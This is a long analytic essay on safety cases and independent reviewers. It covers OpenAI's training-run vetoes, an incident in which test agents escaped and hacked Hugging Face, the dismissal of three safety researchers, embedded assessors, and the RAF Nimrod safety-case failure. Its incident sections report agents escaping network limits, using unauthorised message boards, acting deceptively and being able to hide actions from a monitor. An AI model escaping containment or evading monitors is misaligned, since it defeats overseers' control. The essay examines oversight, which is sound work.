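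Cancelling was also easier than it might have been, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so customers already had a recent model, and OpenAI hoped to train future models from the same base. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the decision as a normal part of business, saying the model would not have been good for users. The company was also under unusual pressure that month. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that an agent in training got past its network restrictions on 20 September, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models involved.

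### Safety cases and vetoes for training runs

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for writing a safety case before a company trains an advanced model by reinforcement learning. In this training, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the desired results. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the safety case and that each should be able to veto the training run.

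A veto gives an objector much more power than a seat on the Safety Advisory Group, whose chair can settle a disagreement and whose advice the leadership can reject. If each reviewer has a 0.3 chance of spotting a fatal flaw, the invented figure used earlier, three managers who judged separately and used their vetoes would stop a flawed run about 66 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7³). If two of them trusted the third, they would stop it 30 per cent of the time. OpenAI's list of reviewers makes such trust quite likely, because the head of safety may know more than the others about containment and the head of research may know more about the run itself.

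The guidelines also hold the senior managers of a training run accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. This could give them a personal reason to take safety work seriously, but it could also discourage them from classifying a minor event as an incident. It also means that the people who approve the run include a manager responsible for it, who can provide a useful extra check but is not an independent reviewer.

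Junior staff may notice problems that none of the three managers sees. Mowshowitz's outline of the guidelines lists dissents together with pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a project has failed and work out why. A pre-mortem allows a junior researcher to describe a failure without accusing anyone, much as the counter-cases did for the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff, so that veto power was not concentrated at one level of management.

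OpenAI presented all this as work in progress. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, it called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said the guidelines covered reinforcement learning but not the use or release of a finished model. The vetoes would therefore not have applied to the GPT-4o launch decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, reported that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review to move from research to internal use and then to release. It added that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from the board's committee. The word "may" leaves unclear when the group has to be consulted.

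Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later proposed a similar requirement for the whole industry. AI companies would have to prove that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they left open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments might have.

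### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its major launches, resigned in autumn 2026 and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic*. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his complaint that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he believes is needed. He blamed a culture that begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", among people who had succeeded through extreme confidence.

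Optimism of this kind can lead managers to overrule testers even when nobody is afraid to voice a doubt. Managers who expect to fix any problem after launch can agree that a tester may be right and still see no reason to wait. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update shows some of this optimism. The company wrote that real-world use helps it notice subtle problems and that it would "keep moving quickly to fix issues", though it distinguished these from the severe risks it tests for extensively before launch. With GPT-4o, it could restore the old version in about a day. Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’* quotes Robinson as writing, "The time for trial and error is over." He worries that a company may not get a second attempt with more capable systems.

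Robinson's criticism is worth taking seriously because his job gave him a close view of how OpenAI presented its safety evidence. However, the passages that Mint and Business Today quote are general and do not identify a launch at which the company overruled a reviewer. Other people have made similar complaints. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 on the unproven allegation that its internal culture put growth and speed ahead of safety.

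OpenAI told Robinson that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. It also said that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, a claim the events of September support. In Mint's account of the reply, OpenAI did not say how it treats employees who think a launch is a mistake. That question had become more pressing after the company dismissed three safety researchers, whom it accused of breaking its rules on sensitive information.

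Robinson asked AI companies to draw more on safety expertise from other fields, and he called for new science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching. He also argued that the industry had to "look deeper than specific rules or new laws". The GPT-4o case partly supports him, because OpenAI's managers heard the testers and still trusted the wrong evidence. But a rule requiring a written answer to the testers would have made those managers explain why users' approval justified dismissing the testers' doubts.

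## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers and its embedded assessors

The GPT-4o testers could at least use the model they were worried about and report to the people who ran the launch. Outside reviewers can do this only if the company gives them access and its staff will talk to them. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was the main technical contact for the outside investigators of the company's most serious incident of 2026. OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues about five weeks after the investigators published their report.

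### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, to investigate. The two organizations published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

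The outside team was Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days instead of the planned two, according to the opening of their report, which the research blog beSpacific (2026) reprinted. OpenAI invited them back twice when the data in earlier drafts were too limited, which suggests that it wanted the work to succeed.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, the dates OpenAI had chosen as the limits of the incident. The agreement allowed the team to investigate only what the agents did, why they did it and how they worked together. It excluded how well OpenAI's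 safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had gone, and whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

These exclusions removed most of the questions about OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI had already said publicly that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. The investigators could not pursue either point. They also did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not vouch for it. A reader who knew only that OpenAI had allowed an independent investigation might assume that somebody had checked the safeguards.

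The investigators couldn't run the model behind most of the activity. OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers too. To get through the transcripts quickly, the investigators relied heavily on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the incident. In one case, an AI analyst described a plainly deceptive act so mildly that its account was misleading. A second AI analyst then suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem. The investigators found no sign of deliberate lying and disclosed the episode in a footnote.

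METR took no payment, but it estimated that it had used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. OpenAI had the right to redact the report, which states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation* argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact what it disliked, refuse future access and stop supplying free use of its models. This goes too far, because the investigators published findings that embarrassed the company, including that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Another commenter wanted the team to withdraw publicly, or at least flag the gap, if OpenAI would not let it examine how the agents' plan began, but withdrawing would have left the public with only OpenAI's account.

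The complaint about scope is harder to answer, and METR itself has asked for a broader scope. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

METR and Redwood were meanwhile trying a closer arrangement with OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and the computers it issued them stayed in the building. They found several new vulnerabilities, one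 of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor.

OpenAI received a 61-page report on the exercise, but the public got only a broad summary. The company could redact the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the fixes. OpenAI got more useful information from the exercise than anyone outside the company who had to decide whether to trust the monitor.

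### The three researchers' account

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026. All three worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions. Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Wang had promoted "pacing", the idea of slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety work can catch up.

They had all voiced alarm in public. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Korbak had said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

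On 8 October the three published separate accounts of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak wrote that the head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but didn't specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in the post, which The Indian Express (2026) printed in full. Korbak believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

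Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. METR declined to comment on the dismissals when asked by NPR, the American public broadcaster. KJZZ published NPR's report as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and when she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not act. She said that her phone mixed the executive's messages with her own and that she opened a sensitive one by mistake. She said she told the executive immediately and asked IT again to end her access.

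Their joint letter went to OpenAI's board members and several internal bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group. In it, they defended each researcher's conduct. They wrote that Korbak believed he was following OpenAI's policies and norms when he talked to the outside evaluators to build trust. They added that the incident was unprecedented and that the company was developing its internal policies during the investigation. In passages published by Financial Express, they wrote that Balesni had kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and coordinated with board members and executives.

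The three denied being the source of a news story about new OpenAI model designs that are harder to monitor. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to preserve the ability to monitor its models, and to support open discussion between its researchers and the wider safety field. In the letter, they also asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

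### OpenAI's account and what outsiders can check

OpenAI first said that the three had broken its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. On 9 October it published a longer note from its research leaders, who said that an internal investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns, writing, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns." OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandled information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

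OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It praised the researchers' willingness to challenge ideas.

Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed all three researchers within days, that Korbak's work included dealing with METR, or that Wang opened an email she should not have seen. The two sides disagree about whether Korbak and Balesni broke any rule, and whether the information breaches were the reason for the dismissals or a pretext.

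The disagreement may come partly from the rules. If OpenAI was writing its policies during the investigation, an employee could follow the working practice of the time and still break a written policy. Both sides' accounts of the messages sent to METR could then be true. That would not explain why the company chose dismissal over a warning, particularly as it says it is extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes. The undisclosed breach could fully explain that choice, but outsiders cannot tell. OpenAI said it generally keeps individual employment matters private, and Korbak said he received nothing in writing.

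The timing is also inconclusive. Dismissing three outspoken safety researchers together looks suspicious, but a single investigation into contacts with outside groups would naturally reach the people who had most of those contacts. Mowshowitz found that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's earlier disputes with staff. One of these involved Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says OpenAI dismissed him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. Such a history is a fair reason for suspicion but weak evidence about what these three researchers did.

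### Why employees might stop talking to reviewers

The dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to outsiders even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Suppose Korbak did send METR something no reasonable employee would have sent. His former colleagues still don't know what it was, so a careful researcher who wants to keep her job would avoid anything that resembles his work, including conversations OpenAI would have been happy for her to have.

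If the researchers' account is right, the lesson for their colleagues is harsher, but they would behave in much the same way. Employees would answer the questions outsiders asked and volunteer nothing. They might also copy a manager into each exchange, which would make it hard to discuss that manager's mistakes. The letter describes former colleagues as afraid to speak, but its writers had an obvious interest in the matter and could no longer watch those colleagues at work.

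This is deference out of fear, like that of the hospital trainees who considered whether it was safe to speak. It can also affect the reviewers. An evaluator who thinks an engineer could lose her job for a frank answer may hesitate to ask for one.

An example with invented numbers shows how much information a review could lose. Four employees know that a safety test is unreliable, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of telling an outside assessor. The assessor then has a 94 per cent chance of hearing about it (1 − 0.5⁴). If a dismissal cuts each employee's chance of telling the assessor to 20 per cent, the assessor's chance of hearing falls to 59 per cent (1 − 0.8⁴). If the company also lets the assessor speak freely to only one of the four, and the others will not speak if the company would know, the assessor's chance falls to 20 per cent.

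OpenAI could repair some of this damage without discussing the three cases. It could publish examples of what staff may tell an assessor, what needs approval and what they must never share, and name someone who can answer quickly when staff are unsure. Mowshowitz argues that statements of support for open dialogue are not enough, because OpenAI would make them whether or not it meant them. He wants signals that would be hard to fake, but accepts that OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons to keep its evidence private.

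### Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations whose staff would serve as embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside an AI company with access to its internal models, records and staff. Depending on the task, they can use source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training). OpenAI said their first assessments would complement its safety cases.

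| Assessor | Subject | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its priorities within that run; a broader study of monitoring awaits an agreed scope |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with nothing published about internal-only models; a further eight weeks or so planned for early 2027 |
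| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's task comes closest to reviewing a safety case. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the models' reasoning would reveal it. Each claim is specific enough for a reviewer to reject. The first is similar to the assumption about training pressure that Anthropic had to correct when METR questioned it.

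Goodfire is less like an independent reviewer. It studies the internal workings of models, and OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but helping a company improve its models is a different job from judging them.

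METR is free to choose its own searches and experiments, but only within a single training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents.

### What the assessors may publish

Apollo will describe its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions or explain their effects.

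The rules on conversations with staff are stricter. Apollo can't publish information from an employee unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report that it declined and explain how this limits the assessment.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a grading program rewarded agents for hiding failed commands. If Apollo finds the same thing in the training records, it can publish the finding. If those records are missing, it must ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refuses, readers will learn only that Apollo could not support part of its conclusion about training, and they won't know whether the reason was a serious fault or a misunderstanding in conversation.

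Such a rule is defensible because employees can be wrong, and a written attestation makes a false statement by the company easier to prove later. But the rule also gives the company control over evidence that exists only in people's memories. If only two or three engineers knew about the grader, a request for attestation could also reveal who had talked.

The restrictions on whom the assessors may meet make this more likely. OpenAI approves certain employees in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo's staff must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, according to an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This would probably discourage an employee who wants to report a problem with her own manager. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic allowed private conversations with volunteers,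 though METR had completed only one interview when it published.

### "Employee-like access"

In September, Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Critics judged the November agreements to be much weaker than that promise.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None had access to Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message each other. She argued that employees help assessors find blind spots because "they tell you what you're missing".

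Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners. But he noted that the projects were short and that none would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An assessor could find that a model behaved well in training and still not know whether the company had overruled anyone who wanted to stop the training run.

The dismissed researchers were harsher. Balesni said that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. When he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, he said, nobody had a good answer. Korbak called the promise "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

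OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no settled standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list, and they can use a process to obtain company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

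OpenAI also linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact from September 2026 that includes independent assessment of safety controls, according to ITPro. The agreements may well satisfy the accord. But Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI cited the accord without mentioning Altman's earlier, stronger promise.

OpenAI has a real security problem. Evaluators work with several AI companies, and Reuters reported in October that the companies feared outside staff could carry proprietary information to rivals. Unrestricted access to Slack would expose salaries, customer details and research plans unrelated to safety. But OpenAI already lets its employees see much of this material under confidentiality rules, and it could require assessors to use company computers on its premises, as it did in the summer. It could also give them search access to safety-related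 channels. The critics are right that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise, even if that promise was unwise.

A proper comparison of OpenAI with Anthropic would compare their contracts. Anthropic has pledged more than OpenAI's contracts provide, but so had Altman. Anthropic has some record of similar work. METR spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring systems earlier in 2026, and in October and November it published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August *Risk Report*. Neither kind of project amounts to giving an evaluator an employee's general access.

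### Legal protection in California and Europe

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that probably includes many safety researchers. A company may not punish them for reporting, on reasonable grounds, that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53.

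The law protects reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR, so it might protect Korbak's warnings to his managers but not his conversations with METR. Even the warnings might not qualify if a court found them too general to describe a specific danger.

If an employee meets these conditions and shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. In a case like Korbak's, OpenAI would have to produce the evidence it has kept private. Large AI companies must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it. The channel gives a dissenting employee an answer, which OpenAI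 did not promise its GPT-4o testers, but it covers only dangers far more serious than a flattering chatbot.

In its existing lawsuit, California claims that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The attorney general wants a judge to order changes in the company's practices. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The case could give the state access to internal records that the embedded assessors have no right to see, but it would not by itself protect an employee who talks to the assessors.

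The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, deals more broadly with how a company treats disagreement. Signatories to its safety chapter commit to promoting a healthy risk culture. The code's examples include letting staff challenge decisions about severe risks, giving risk assessors enough independence, and surveying staff anonymously about whether they feel comfortable raising concerns. Such a survey could show whether the October dismissals had frightened OpenAI's staff, if employees trusted that it was anonymous.

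Another of the code's examples of a healthy culture is a company that does not retaliate against workers who give the authorities information they reasonably believe to be true about severe risks. The code counts dismissal, demotion, legal action and poor performance reviews as retaliation. But the code is voluntary, and a sign of a healthy culture is harder to enforce than a plain prohibition. The code's protection, like California's, is clearest for an employee who goes to a public authority. Someone who wants to tell an embedded assessor about a doubtful test before it becomes a matter for the authorities still depends mostly on her employer's own rules.

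## The Nimrod safety case and its independent adviser

The critics of OpenAI's agreements wanted its assessors to see more documents and talk to more people. This access helps only if reviewers use it. QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, was the independent adviser on the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force (RAF) reconnaissance aircraft. QinetiQ approved the main analysis without reading any of the reports. In September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died.

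The Defence Secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to investigate the wider causes. He published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) after two years' work. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces his executive summary, in which he calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

### How fuel reached a hot pipe

XV230 had recently refuelled in the air when its crew received fire and smoke warnings almost simultaneously. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) told an oil and gas conference that the fire was in a part of the lower fuselage with no crew access or automatic extinguishers. Six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet.

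An RAF board of inquiry concluded that escaping fuel had probably touched a hot-air duct. Haddon-Cave agreed and thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling. He traced the danger to three design decisions: Hawker Siddeley fitted the hot duct in about 1969, and British Aerospace extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and made air-to-air refuelling a permanent feature in about 1989. A safety case should have identified the danger of this combination.

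### How a fire hazard became "Tolerable"

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had begun in 2001 and continued until 2005. It cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. BAE Systems, the successor to the Nimrod's manufacturers, carried out the first two phases. Its customer, the Nimrod Integrated Project Team, which managed the aircraft within the Ministry of Defence, carried out the third. QinetiQ advised the project team.

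BAE knew the aircraft's history better than anyone, but it was also assessing designs it had inherited from its predecessors. It left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open", meaning unresolved, and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Many entries contained only a vague recommendation for further work. Hazard H73, the hot duct, was both Open and Unclassified.

An Open hazard is much like an unanswered defeater. Somebody had identified and recorded the danger, but the safety case gave no good reason to believe that the aircraft was protected against it.

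At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the task properly and that they could sign it off. Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left Open and Unclassified. The project team accepted the work without reading the reports carefully. It then judged the remaining risks itself and rated hazard H73 "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave said this rating was plainly wrong.

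BAE did not assess H73 properly, and the project team gave it a reassuring label on what Haddon-Cave called an inadequate and unrealistic basis. The team should have re-examined H73 after a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, but it didn't.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. That is uncertain, because the ministry would also have had to pay for repairs and make them in time. But the hazard was already on BAE's list, so finding it would not have required unusual insight.

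### What QinetiQ read and asked

The person QinetiQ sent to the critical handover meeting had not been properly briefed. According to the executive summary that Parallel Project Training reproduces, QinetiQ's representatives asked no intelligent questions at the key meetings. QinetiQ didn't check whether BAE had judged the risks appropriately or included evidence that protections were in place. It then signed off the work, contrary to the relevant regulations and standards.

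QinetiQ had not done the reading that might have led it to object, so no one had to talk it out of an objection. BAE presented the task as complete, and QinetiQ agreed on that basis. Haddon-Cave called QinetiQ's approach "fundamentally lax and compliant". He accepted that BAE had lulled both QinetiQ and the project team into a false sense of security, but a reviewer's job includes checking whether the developer's account is true.

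QinetiQ could probably have discovered that BAE had not finished by checking a few hazards at random, provided that the reports showed each hazard's status. If 40 per cent of the hazards on a long list are Open, a random sample of five has a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of including at least one, and a sample of ten has a chance of over 99 per cent. QinetiQ would not have needed to understand the hot-air system to make this check, and it could then have asked for the total number of Open hazards.

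The six reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had little contact with the company, but they read its argument and tested each step. On Nimrod, QinetiQ could meet the developer and the customer in person but learned less. The project team and QinetiQ both relied on BAE's account, so QinetiQ's approval added almost no evidence. It also did some harm, because it made the safety case look as though two organisations had checked it.

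QinetiQ never clarified its role, and the project team never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case. Nimrod is therefore poor evidence about what a well-briefed adviser with a clear task can achieve. It supports the narrower conclusion that an adviser who is independent on paper provides no protection if they don't test the safety case's argument.

### Rank and the missing supervisor

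The project team gave a relatively junior person day-to-day management of the safety case without adequate supervision. BAE's managers on the project included its chief airworthiness engineer. A junior official would have found it hard to tell such people that their work was unfinished, particularly with an independent adviser in the room who seemed content. This is an inference. Haddon-Cave criticises senior officers for being absent and does not accuse them of silencing anyone on the project.

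The team's leader, Group Captain George Baber, was himself less closely supervised than before. In *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, Haddon-Cave explains that the ministry had removed a tier of senior officers from the chain of responsibility for airworthiness (an aircraft's fitness to fly safely). Baber said he felt "abandoned". His team's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20 per cent in five years. A former senior RAF officer recalled that ambitious officers had once needed to be on top of airworthiness, but that by 2004 getting ahead meant being "on top of your budget".

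Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained why Baber and a colleague, Wing Commander Michael Eagles, gave the safety case too little attention, but did not excuse it.

Rank had a more obvious effect on how an earlier warning was received. In 1998 an official team reviewing the Nimrod fleet reported low staffing, declining experience and a growing conflict between shrinking resources and rising demands. Notes of a meeting about the report dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". "Crew-room level" is partly a criticism of who held the concerns. Yet aircrew and maintainers were well placed to notice that they were overstretched, and Haddon-Cave heard many of the same complaints from them ten years later.

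### From government laboratory to contractor

Until shortly before the handover meetings, the ministry got independent technical advice from its own Defence Evaluation and Research Agency. In 2001 the government split the agency to create QinetiQ, as part of a partial privatisation described in the *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-Fourth Report*. On the Nimrod, QinetiQ was therefore a contractor advising a customer that wanted the safety case finished.

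Haddon-Cave found flaws in the relationships among the ministry, BAE and QinetiQ, and recommended a new strategy for dealing with industry. His findings do not establish that QinetiQ approved the work to protect future contracts. A simpler commercial explanation is that reading long technical reports takes paid staff time, and a reviewer with a vague role can easily avoid doing it. One contract is not enough evidence to decide who should pay reviewers in general.

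Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes how the ministry accepted BAE's work with little challenge and, in Haddon-Cave's words, "outsourced its thinking". He wanted the ministry to be an "intelligent customer", with enough of its own expertise to judge what it had bought.

### Thirty years without a fire

Almost everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This assumption probably did more damage than rank or money, because it gave people at all three organisations the same reason not to look closely. It implied that the safety case was only paperwork and that an unfinished entry was a clerical problem.

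The flying record was weaker evidence than it seemed because the aircraft had changed between 1969 and 2004. British Aerospace had modified the hot-air system and later added permanent refuelling equipment, so at most 15 of the 30 years could count as a test of the final combination. The Nimrods were also getting old, and the RAF had begun to use them more heavily in the late 1990s. People had grown used to the fuel leaks of the 1970s and 1980s.

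Even a spotless record would not have ruled out a serious risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet has refuelled in the air 5,000 times without a fire. The usual 95 per cent upper limit on the risk is then about 3 divided by 5,000, or 0.06 per cent per refuelling. At that rate, the chance of at least one fire in the next 1,000 refuellings would be about 45 per cent. The true risk could be far lower, but the record alone cannot establish that, so a safety case also needs an analysis of the design.

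### BAE apologises and QinetiQ asks for time

Haddon-Cave named and criticised ten people: three at BAE, three in the project team, two at QinetiQ and two former heads of the ministry's logistics organisation. BAE first responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. There is some truth in this, since most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could examine it, but whether BAE had finished the hazard analysis does not depend on what caused the fire.

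The day after publication, BAE Systems went further. Its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) acknowledged failings in how the company had applied its own procedures between 2001 and 2004, accepted full responsibility for them and apologised unreservedly. Haddon-Cave had made the more serious accusation that BAE deliberately withheld the number of Open hazards. News Sniffer's *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*, an archived press report, quotes his judgement that BAE had been "a company in denial" throughout his review.

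QinetiQ said it wanted time to digest the report before responding in detail, and that it would seek to learn from it. Bob Ainsworth, the Defence Secretary, apologised on behalf of the ministry and the RAF and acknowledged that they had failed in their duty. Haddon-Cave rejected a coroner's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety", and instead blamed structure, culture and procedure. His explanation is fair, because the people involved did hold meetings about safety, even though they didn't read the reports.

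### Duty holders, a regulator and "Risk Cases"

According to Haddon-Cave, the Ministry of Defence had so many committees and rules before the accident that it was hard to tell who was responsible for what. He recommended clearly identified duty holders, named people who are each responsible for a risk, in the front-line commands, the parts of the armed forces that operate the aircraft. Under the ministry's *SMP13. In-Service Safety Management System*, a project's safety committee can treat a risk as acceptable only within what the duty holder is willing to accept.

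Naming one person as duty holder makes it harder for committee members to assume that somebody else has checked, but it doesn't make that person sceptical. He may accept a risk too readily because he needs the aircraft for an operation, or unknowingly because he was given a misleading summary. He therefore still needs a reviewer who will tell him which hazards are Open.

The Military Aviation Authority, formed in April 2010, regulates and oversees military flying. Haddon-Cave wanted the people who set and enforced safety rules to be independent of those who operated the aircraft. The project team had been trying to save money and keep an old fleet flying while judging whether it was safe. A separate regulator can object without damaging its own budget or timetable, although the Authority remains inside the ministry.

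Haddon-Cave also wanted to change the documents, complaining that many military safety cases were long, obscure and written by consultants who might never have seen the aircraft. Some were little more than "archaeology", in which people collected old design records instead of analysing the aircraft afresh. Auditors tended to check how a safety case had been produced and ignore its content, so they could approve a bad argument if the right steps had been followed.

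Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", so that writers would look for dangers rather than try to confirm safety. He wanted them to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". A shorter document is harder to sign without reading, and a hazard whose analysis is unfinished is easier to spot in it. "Home-grown" means that the ministry writes its own, with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. They know the aircraft better than a consultant does, but they may be just as convinced that it is safe.

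Haddon-Cave called for a "questioning culture", in which people routinely ask "Can you show me?" and "Can you prove it?" He distrusted comfortable consensus and liked to have a "Mr Awkward" at the back of a safety meeting. QinetiQ could have taken that role at the handover.

### Did the reforms work?

UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records that within two months Ainsworth explained to MPs how the government would create the new authority and change its management of airworthiness and its relations with industry. In 2013 Haddon-Cave said that the government had accepted almost all of his recommendations, and that the authority was well on the way to becoming a world-class organisation.

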